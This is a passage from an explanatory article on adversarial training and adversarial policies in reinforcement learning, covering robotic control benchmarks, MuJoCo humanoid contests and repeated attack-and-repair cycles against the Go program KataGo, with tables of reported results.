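A single pole is easy to balance, so an unrestrained adversary may do little damage in training and leave CoDRA little to improve. The ratio also lacks the guarantee of H-infinity control, because it describes one particular adversary instead of the worst possible disturbance. The tests used constant forces, so they don't show how the controllers would perform against a newly trained opponent.

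### Steadier estimates of future reward

Other fixes leave the game mostly unchanged and improve the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. A changing adversary makes this harder to estimate, because the same action may lead to a good result at one point in training and a fall later. If the estimates are wrong, the policy learns the wrong behavior.

*UACER* (December 2025) uses several critics and combines their estimates as

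$$Q_E = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\,\sigma_Q,$$

where $\mu_Q$ is their average, $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation and $n$ counts training iterations. The weight $\beta(n)$ starts at about 1 and shrinks towards zero. Early on, a player therefore favours actions that its critics disagree about, which encourages it to explore. Later, it relies on the average.

Largely the same researchers took another approach in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026), which describes a method called RACER. It penalises two critics for disagreeing and changes the adversary's reward to

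$$r_a = -(r_p + R(s)),$$

where $r_p$ is the protagonist's reward and $R(s)$ is a measure of risk, such as how far a walker's torso has dropped below a safe height. The adversary loses reward when the robot is already close to falling, so it learns to ease off. On a walking task, easing off in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than pushing harder in them.

An adversary trained this way would be a poor tool for finding failures. A tester wants to know which push makes the robot fall, but RACER's adversary has an incentive to avoid states where the robot falls. The other fixes that restrain the adversary during training can cause the same conflict. An engineer who uses one still needs a separate, unrestrained adversary to test the finished policy.

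Both groups of experiments included such a test. The protagonist was frozen, and an adversary was then trained against it. The table shows the protagonist's returns against that adversary, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 |
| Ensemble of critics | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 |

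The ensemble of critics did much better on two harder tasks. On one of them, a hopping task, it scored 97, and no other method scored above 16. Its training was steadier on three of the four tasks, but on Cheetah-Run its performance dropped more between evaluations than RARL's did.

It is hard to tell how reliable the smaller gains are. The two papers report the same figures for RARL and QARL on Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, but *UACER* labels the ± as a standard error and the later paper as a standard deviation. The ensemble's gain over RARL on Walker-Run is clear if the ± is a standard deviation, but could be chance if it is a standard error, because the individual runs would then have differed more than twice as much. RACER's gains over RARL on these two tasks are uncertain either way.

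QARL also did no better than RARL on Walker-Run in this study, and only slightly better on Cheetah-Run, even though the experiments built on QARL's published code. QARL's large advantage in the original 15-task comparison may therefore depend on the choice of tasks and tests.

### Paying for rare events

None of these repairs necessarily solves the third problem. The delivery drone from the first section has no trouble learning, but its minimax policy still earns a reward of 6 in calm weather instead of 10. Getting the higher reward requires changing the objective.

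Schott and colleagues offer a way to set how much worst-case performance should count. A fixed limit on an attack can be too harsh on their narrow bridge and too mild elsewhere, so they limit the damage instead. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best return an agent can still get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

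The adversary can do the most damage when $\alpha = 0$ and none when $\alpha = 1$. If it does as much damage as $\alpha$ allows, the agent switches to a safer action only when the worst-case gain is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions.

For the drone, switching from Fast to Slow raises the worst result by 29, from −25 to 4, and lowers the calm-weather result by 4. At $\alpha = 0.6$, Fast scores −4 and Slow scores 5.2, so the drone still flies Slow. It would choose Fast only if $\alpha$ were above about 0.88. The rule makes the trade-off explicit, but like the minimax objective it ignores how often gusts and headwinds occur, so an operator would have to account for that when choosing $\alpha$.

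For neural networks, Schott and colleagues estimate these values instead of computing them, so the limit is only approximate. They tested the method on HalfCheetah with altered observations, starting from a trained policy. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training agents at random strengths made them robust to a wider range, and reward-preserving attacks with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still, both with and without an attack at test time. The evidence is limited to one robot and three training runs per setting.

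### Adversaries that alter observations

Training against altered observations causes some of the largest losses in ordinary reward, but attacks on observations also show most clearly why engineers might accept a loss. Li and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, Ant, with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. It earned a return of 5,381 under normal conditions and 5,329 when they added random noise to its observations. A learned adversary, with the same limit on the size of each change, reduced the return to −1,398. In a second kind of attack, a learned adversary chose how the robot's action should change, and a gradient calculation found an observation that would cause that change. This reduced the return to −3,107.

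They then trained robots in a zero-sum game against an adversary that altered the robots' observations. Each cell in the table gives the return under normal conditions, then the lowest return under any of six attacks. The last column is for BAR-PPO, their proposed fix.

| Robot | PPO | Zero-sum training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
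| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Zero-sum training made each robot much harder to attack, but HalfCheetah's ordinary return fell by nearly three-quarters. To explain this, Li and colleagues picture every possible policy as a point on a landscape, with its return as the height. Gradient-based learning moves uphill until no small step leads higher. The adversary lowers the returns of fragile policies a lot and those of robust ones only a little, which creates valleys between the hills. The best policy may still be the highest point, but a learner that starts elsewhere can get stuck on a low hill, with a policy that is robust but performs poorly at the task.

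In a toy problem with two states and two actions, small enough to check directly, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a local optimum worse than the best policy. For larger problems, zero-sum training provably approaches a point where small changes no longer help, under assumptions about smoothness. The proof does not establish that this point is the best policy.

Their fix has the adversary look for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, instead of the one that leads to the lowest return. This makes the valleys shallower, and on its own it raised ordinary returns by 75% to 156% compared with zero-sum training. BAR-PPO also mixes in ordinary training without an adversary. It beat plain PPO's ordinary return on Hopper and Walker2d and came within 7% of it on the other two robots.

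The repaired policies still lose a lot of return under attack. Hopper's falls from 3,684 to 1,340, and an attack beyond the six tested might lower it further. These scores also don't show whether the policies are safe. In Liu and colleagues' tests, attacks that pushed actions far from normal did not generally cause more safety violations. A policy trained against a similar adversary may therefore have encountered few of the attacks that do cause violations.

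### Whether the loss is inherent

Whether making a policy more robust must worsen its normal performance depends on whether the allowed disturbances can change which action is best. Li and colleagues assume they can't. Earlier theory shows that, under this assumption, some policy is both the best under normal conditions and the most robust, so any loss in performance comes from failing to find it. The assumption is plausible for a small error in a camera image, which doesn't change the right way to steer. Without the assumption, such a policy may not exist.

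The BAR-PPO results support the view that optimisation causes most of the loss in these tests. Zero-sum training lowered ordinary return on HalfCheetah by 3,636 points, while the repaired method lowered it by only 211. The remaining loss could come from robustness itself or from an incomplete repair.

The best evidence that the worst-case objective itself can hurt performance comes from problems small enough to solve exactly. Schott and colleagues computed a worst-case policy for an agent moving on a grid, using a method that avoids the difficulties of training neural networks. When the set of allowed disturbances was large, the policy avoided the path to the goal altogether. Better optimisation can't fix that, because the policy is already optimal for the worst-case objective. The drone's minimax policy is another example.

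But the drone has to give up reward in calm weather only because it chooses its speed before it meets the weather. If it could see the weather first, it could fly Fast in calm air and Slow otherwise, with the same worst case of 4. Zero-sum training might still fail to teach it this, because the adversary would keep choosing gusts and the drone would get no practice in calm air. Including ordinary episodes in training, as BAR-PPO does, may therefore recover some of the lost ordinary performance.

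## Simulated humanoids defeated by policies trained against them

Pinto and colleagues used an adversary to make a robot more robust, whereas Gleave and colleagues tried to make already trained agents fail. Gleave's group coined the term "adversarial policies", and their best-known example is a simulated humanoid that beats a trained runner while lying on the ground.

### An attacker that controls only a body

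A team at OpenAI had trained the victims and released them publicly. It used self-play, in which agents learn by playing against each other or against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues attacked these agents in four games in the MuJoCo simulator:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper.
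- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids try to make each other fall in a round arena.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The attacker controls only the victim's opponent. It can't apply outside forces to the victim, as Pinto's adversary could, or falsify the victim's observations. But the victim observes the positions of its opponent's joints, so the attacker can change part of the victim's input by moving the opponent. The attacker can play against the victim any number of times but has no access to the victim's network.

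Because the victim's policy was fixed, Gleave and colleagues could train each adversary with PPO, an ordinary single-agent algorithm, for 20 million time steps. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. OpenAI had trained the victims for between 680 and 1,360 million steps, so each adversary trained for less than 3% as many. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The games are zero-sum, like Pinto's, but the victim no longer learns.

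### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The exact movements mattered, because a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move each won less than 1% of games.

The adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground, and it beat most of the kickers. This result is weaker evidence because a goalkeeper wins if the kicker fails to score, and even random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of games.

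In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. The attack worked poorly in Sumo Ants.

### Why the runner falls

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary was physically interfering with the runner or affecting it through the runner's observations. They masked the runner by replacing the blocker's position in its input with a fixed, typical starting position. The blocker's body was still there, and the runner's policy was unchanged. The table shows how often each blocker won.

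| | Normal runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which couldn't see its opponent, almost always beat the adversary, so the attack must work through what the runner observes. An ideal decision-maker can never do worse on average by having more information, but this runner did much worse when it could see the adversary. Masking is still a poor defence, because a runner that can't see a normal blocker often loses to it.

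The table also shows that neither runner is better against both blockers, so the runners have no consistent ranking. This is surprising, since in human football professionals reliably beat amateurs. Gleave and colleagues point out that self-play relies on a consistent ranking, so that beating the current opponent is a sign of general progress.

In a second test, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's network, the numbers its layers compute at each step, and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely under this model. But those from games against a random opponent were only slightly more likely, and random blockers almost never won. Unusual activations therefore can't fully explain why the victim loses to the adversary.

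In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Gleave guessed that a kicker may learn to step away from the side towards which the goalkeeper is leaning. If the goalkeeper's limbs are in an extreme position, this response could become large enough to make the kicker lose its balance. Gleave also said that the OpenAI team had pushed a victim with random forces and found it quite robust. If so, robustness to the kind of pushes Pinto's group studied gave little protection against an opponent's posture.

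Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of their input. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 numbers of the victim's input in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where the attack did worse. But Gleave told Filan that the four-legged Ants are also physically steadier, which could explain the difference just as well.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) provide better evidence in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. In their version of the game Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. The attack failed in the basic game. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other meaningless tokens, without changing the movement or the rewards. The attack succeeded when the players had 50 or more tokens to choose from and failed when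 they had fewer than 25. An optimal player would ignore the tokens, but the victims had not learned to.

### Retraining the victim and attacking again

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary that had beaten it. That adversary's win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker.

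The researchers also trained a runner against both the adversary and the normal blocker, choosing one at random for each game. This runner resisted the adversary about as well as the runner trained only against the adversary, and its performance against the normal blocker fell less. The normal blocker's win rate still rose from about 48% to 57%, which Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, calls a small drop in the runner's performance.

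They then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Retraining had apparently removed the runners' weakness to strange postures.

The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it had both weaknesses from the start and the first attack revealed only one. If a retrained agent beats its old adversary, that shows only that it can withstand one known attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports the same sequence of attack, repair and new attack with a Go program.

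In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues later found that retraining against their stronger adversaries made agents more resistant. According to Czempin and Gleave, Guo and Wu's team did not test the retrained agents against adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one doesn't

The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, so the runner can win at most 14% against its worst possible opponent. The runner and its normal opponent were also not at a Nash equilibrium, since the blocker gained 39 percentage points by changing its policy.

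The attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a victim is. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) trains a second network to imitate the victim, uses its predictions to guide the adversary, and reports significantly more wins and draws than earlier methods. The 2020 results therefore probably understated how exploitable such agents are.

A failed attack may mean only that the search missed a weakness. Gleave told Filan that the team also took a normal opponent, which already won many games, and continued training it against the fixed victim, but it did not improve. With only that result, they might have concluded that the victim had no serious weakness. Adversaries that started from random behaviour found one.

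Timbers and colleagues had a similar problem in chess. Their trained opponent learned to beat an early version of a chess agent but not later versions. They think the opponent never won a game against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from. The full agent was still beatable, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5.

Gleave pointed out in the same interview that an agent could play perfectly against every opponent but one. If an engineer added a detector that recognised this opponent and made the agent resign, tests against thousands of other opponents would find nothing wrong, but the agent would be fully exploitable. No one would build this on purpose, but self-play may leave similar small gaps. Gleave still recommends attacking safety-critical agents before deployment, because average results did not reveal these failures.

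### Training against many opponents

Self-play may leave gaps because an agent meets too few kinds of opponent, and training it against more kinds could help. Czempin and Gleave trained a protagonist against a population of opponents that differed only in the random weights their networks started with. The protagonist and its opponents took turns learning, so this defence is a form of co-training. Czempin and Gleave then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it.

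In Laser Tag, a game in which two players try to hit each other with light beams, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of a self-play agent that had trained for 25 million. It needed almost twice as many steps against an agent that had trained with 80 opponents. That gain is small relative to the extra training, since training the agent and its 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone.

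Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too. But their average results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, apparently because the attack was unstable. Population training looks like the better defence if we measure the time to the first successful attack, but not if we compare results after a long attack.

The defence took much less computation in Simple Push, where two opponents were enough and more gave no clear benefit. When the attacker trained for as long as the protected aggressor had, the aggressor did about as well as a self-play aggressor did against its usual opponent. Attackers that trained for longer gained a small advantage. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows. They also argue that some owners can limit how often outsiders play against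 an agent, and that a defence may then be useful even if it only doubles the attacker's training time.

#### Aiming for an equilibrium

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *PATROL* that repeated retraining is the wrong approach because the two players may circle without ever settling, as in the $xy$ game. Their method, also called PATROL, trains more than one policy for each player and searches directly for a Nash equilibrium. They tested it on the four games above, as well as a table-tennis game and the strategy game StarCraft II.

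New adversaries generally won less often against PATROL's agents than against self-play agents, although the difference was unclear in Sumo Ants. On average, they also did no better than the opponents PATROL had trained. Where OpenAI's released agents were available as ordinary opponents, PATROL's agents did better against them than the self-play agents did. The extra robustness required extra computing time but caused no visible loss of ordinary performance.

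Guo and colleagues prove that their method converges to an equilibrium under certain assumptions, including that returns change smoothly with the policies. The proof doesn't establish what win rate an equilibrium policy guarantees, or that a particular humanoid had reached the equilibrium when training stopped. The evidence that it had is that the attacks failed, and this evidence has the limits already described.

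Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) get a related guarantee in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* by making the attacker learn much faster than the victim. The attacker stays close to its best reply, so each of the victim's updates improves its result against a nearly worst-case opponent. For policies that list a separate probability for every action in every state, they prove that the victim's policies approach the most robust one on average. With neural networks in a simulated sumo game, this training was steadier than updating both players at the same rate, and new attackers won less often against the resulting victims.

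A fast adversary ruined training in Huang and colleagues' highway task, where the blocked car had no useful response. But a sumo wrestler presumably always has one, so a faster adversary can help it learn.

#### More than two players, or shared goals

These defences are harder to apply outside two-player contests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to retrain StarCraft II agents against three fixed adversaries, which did not converge and significantly affected the agents' play even without an attack. In the same study, PATROL was effective in a zero-sum game with one victim and one adversary.

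Attacks are harder to interpret when agents share a goal, because an adversary can lower its partner's reward by ruining the task for both of them. A low reward is then little evidence of a weakness in the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage and proposes a training method that prevents it. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, self-sabotage made scores misleadingly low when agents were paired with unfamiliar partners.

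### Taking away the victim's options

Self-play agents can also fail when an attacker changes which actions they can take. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an adversary to remove legal actions at chosen points in small poker games. A removed action could represent a broken motor or a switched-off software service. In four versions of the game, agents lost 2.2 to 4.8 times as much per hand as they did when actions disappeared at random.

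The choice of decision points accounts for much of the damage. In one of these games, Kujur found that agents lost 2.32 per hand when the adversary chose the decision points and 1.03 when the same number were chosen at random. The adversary did most harm by removing options at decision points that came up often and where the right choice mattered a lot.

Unlike the runner, these victims kept learning during the attack, but it didn't help them. A trained agent lost 0.58 per hand when it first met the missing actions in testing, but 2.65 after it had continued training without them. One likely reason is that its opponent was also learning and could exploit the forced moves. A new agent trained from scratch under the same restrictions lost about as much, 2.71 per hand.

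These losses differ from the runner's fall because the poker agents had lost moves they needed, whereas the runner had a bad habit that further training could remove. Training with randomly missing actions reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 per hand, a difference within the uncertainty of the results, and a second random method didn't help. Kujur suggests instead giving agents backup options at the most important decisions. The experiments covered only small games with at most five actions per decision, so it is unclear how well the results apply to robots with continuous movements.

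## Go programs attacked, retrained and attacked again

Retraining fixed one weakness in the humanoid runner, but the next adversary beat it by tripping it. One round of retraining can't show whether more rounds would eventually remove all the weaknesses. Researchers have taken this cycle of attack and retraining much further with KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. KataGo also plays better than the best humans, whereas the simulated humanoids were not especially skilled, so their failures might just have reflected poor play.

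*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) argues that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to make an agent robust, because an opponent can only place a stone or pass, the game is already adversarial, and worst-case play can improve without necessarily reducing ordinary strength.

### A program that learns by playing itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

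Given a position, KataGo's neural network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then tries promising moves and likely replies, using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the training loop in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026). The network plays better with search than without it. KataGo therefore plays many games against itself using search, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and who won. A better network makes the search stronger, and the loop repeats.

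Self-play is a form of co-training, since both sides of a zero-sum game learn, although neither is a specialised adversary. In theory it should leave nothing to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In one of them, fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the average of its opponent's past play, and in a two-player zero-sum game these averages approach an equilibrium. In Go without draws, a player at equilibrium would win at least half its games against any opponent if it played each colour equally often.

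Real self-play falls short of this ideal because KataGo's search is limited and its network learns mainly from positions that come up in its own games. If the network misjudges some rare kind of position, neither side can exploit the mistake, because both use the same network. The mistake then has almost no effect on results in self-play, so training does little to correct it.

### An adversary that amateurs can beat

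Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers looked for such mistakes by training an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary played by the same rules as KataGo, but its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

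Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different adversary. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The new adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. Perfect play would guarantee KataGo a win rate of at least 50%, but it won only about 3% of games, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of games at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

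Human amateurs beat this adversary easily. It had learned how to beat KataGo, but had not become good at Go.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

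### Showing KataGo the positions it misjudged

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against that network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

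The repair was incomplete partly because KataGo learned the end of the attack first. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that most of the early improvement came in positions only a few moves before the capture. An attacker could still win by making the loss inevitable earlier. Successive networks had to learn to handle positions from progressively earlier in the attack.

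Tseng and colleagues attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on the hand-made positions for more than twice as long. The share of self-play games that started from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent. An adversary using the ring attack still won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to the training data in February 2024. Another adversary, which built bigger rings, then beat the May network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

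#### A weakness that had nothing to do with rings

Tseng's group also looked for a different kind of failure by taking an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned the ring attack, and training it against the December 2023 network. The resulting "gift" attack won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the group considers KataGo superhuman.

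The attack relies on superko, a rule against moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a place where it then needs to recapture one, and superko forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. According to the project's page on *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine copied the attack successfully only against KataGo at one visit. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

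In a reply to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu suggests that KataGo makes this mistake because superko almost never affects which move is best and similar shapes come up harmlessly in normal games. Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change with the version of the superko rule, so the network had apparently learned to ignore a rule that very occasionally decides the game. Because the disaster is only two or three moves away, extra search finds it more easily than the danger to a ring.

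### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Hand-made positions can cover only weaknesses that someone has already found. Tseng's group therefore tried to automate the cycle, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. Each of nine rounds had two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train KataGo until its win rate stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
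2. Hold the new KataGo network fixed and continue training the adversary until it wins most games at a chosen level of search, or until it reaches a limit on computation.

The defence worked well against attacks it had seen. At 256 visits, each new network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games, though rarely all, against the adversary it trained with. The last network also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the ninth-round adversary, which was trained against that network, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

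The adversary's 42% win rate reveals a serious flaw in the network because the adversary plays a weak, peculiar strategy that a human could defend against. The win rate alone would not establish that the network is exploitable, since even a perfect player might win only half its games. Tseng and colleagues therefore also judge robustness by whether a program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, and by how much computation an attacker needs.

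Some of the intermediate results made the repairs look more effective than they were. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the networks they were attacking, but the ninth adversary beat the same networks, even when those networks used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training, and that the networks they failed to beat were no more robust than the last network.

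#### How far this was from solving the game

The alternating updates resemble those in RARL, and the reward is again zero-sum. But nine rounds are very few for reaching an equilibrium, which would require each side to respond well to everything the other could do. Each adversary also started from the previous one, which made it less likely to find an attack other than capturing rings. All nine captured rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them.

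Co-training can also fail because the players cycle through the same strategies, as in the *xy* game. Cycling does not seem to have been the main problem here. KataGo's training data included games from all the earlier rounds, and its later networks could still beat the old adversaries. Later adversaries also generally beat the old networks. If the players had been cycling, some old strategies should have started working again. KataGo seems to have kept its defences against the attacks it had trained on, but failed to generalise to new variants.

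Tseng's group checked this with another adversary, which had no access to the networks from the first eight rounds. Like the gift adversary, it started from a version that had not yet learned to capture rings. It found its own variant of the ring attack and won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits.

The defence also made the network weaker at normal Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the one retrained nine times. Perfect play would be both strong and unexploitable, so the drop in strength must come from the training method. Playing a weak adversary in 18% of games may have left less time to learn normal Go.

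### Changing the network

As far as Tseng and colleagues could tell, KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack all used convolutional networks, which might explain their vulnerability. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so the network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on a large ring. Wu had suggested this explanation.

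To test whether a different type of network would be less vulnerable, Tseng's group trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. An adversary given further training won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

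In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. They had two networks play the original adversary from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed, 30 times per position. The purely convolutional network lost 70% of games, and the mixed one lost 24%.

The network's design therefore affects how well it evaluates these positions. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's May 2023 network had done even better than the mixed network against the original adversary, but after about 50% more training, that adversary won nearly half its games against the May 2023 network.

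### Why KataGo doesn't learn the general lesson

Humans can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, so it is surprising that KataGo can train on many examples and still lose to a variant. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because both sides share blind spots.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that self-play does not fully explain the weakness. Their 19-by-19 networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games against the adversary. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of relevant examples would explain both cases.

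Wu told Go Magic how that shortage could lead to a mistake. A group is safe from capture if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Some apparent eyes are false, because the opponent can eventually force the group's owner to fill them in. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because stones that look disconnected at the eye may be connected around the loop. A network trained mostly on ordinary groups will tend to apply the ordinary pattern to loops as well.

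More examples help, but rings vary in many features, which can combine in a vast number of ways. In the same reply to *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of these features, such as the size of the ring, the size of its eye, whether the stones inside it are safe, and how many empty points surround each group. An adversary that finds one combination KataGo misjudges can keep winning with it, so it gains nothing by looking for others. Nine adversaries may therefore reveal only a handful of flaws.

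This seems the best explanation of why the repairs failed, because it also explains why they worked against old attacks. It doesn't settle whether training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks would be enough. Tseng and colleagues think it might be, but their method for producing attacks is slow. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They also suggest methods that search for an equilibrium more directly or train against a population of opponents, as Czempin and Gleave did in smaller games.

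### Attacks that take more work

None of the repairs stopped new attacks, but both studies of KataGo report that the repairs increased the computation needed for a successful attack. The table gives computation in GPU-days. A GPU-day is one day of computing on one V100, a graphics processor used to train neural networks. Each adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

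| Network attacked | Attack | Adversary's win rate | GPU-days | Share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, before the repairs | Ring | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |
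| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, found separately | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% |

The first row shows 10% instead of the earlier 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The percentage in the last row is high because the transformer had comparatively little training. Most of that adversary's total compute also came from the original attack, and adapting it took only about 400 GPU-days.

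Repair helped most clearly at high levels of search. The original adversary won 82% of games against the undefended network even at a million visits, while none of the attacks on KataGo's repaired networks did as well at 65,536. The separately found ring attack stopped improving at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, a level at which the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network. Nine rounds of repair gave less protection when the network searched little. At 256 visits, the separate adversary was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had reached that rate against the undefended network.

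Later attacks on KataGo sometimes took less compute than earlier ones. The adversaries that used rings to beat the December 2023 and May 2024 networks both started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The first needed about 1,100 more GPU-days of training. The second needed only about 300, even though the May 2024 network had more adversarial training and lost more often. An attacker who keeps old adversaries can therefore beat a newly retrained network with fairly little extra compute. Adversarial training protects better against an attacker who has to start from scratch or can't play thousands of games against a copy of the program.

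People could still use the attacks themselves. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the ring attack designed for the December 2023 network, and won at 512 visits. The newer attack with bigger rings was easier to copy, and worked on the third attempt against the same network at 4,096 visits.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have kept adding examples of rings to its training data. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there can always be some unusual combination of ring, eyes and surrounding groups that the network has not learned to handle.

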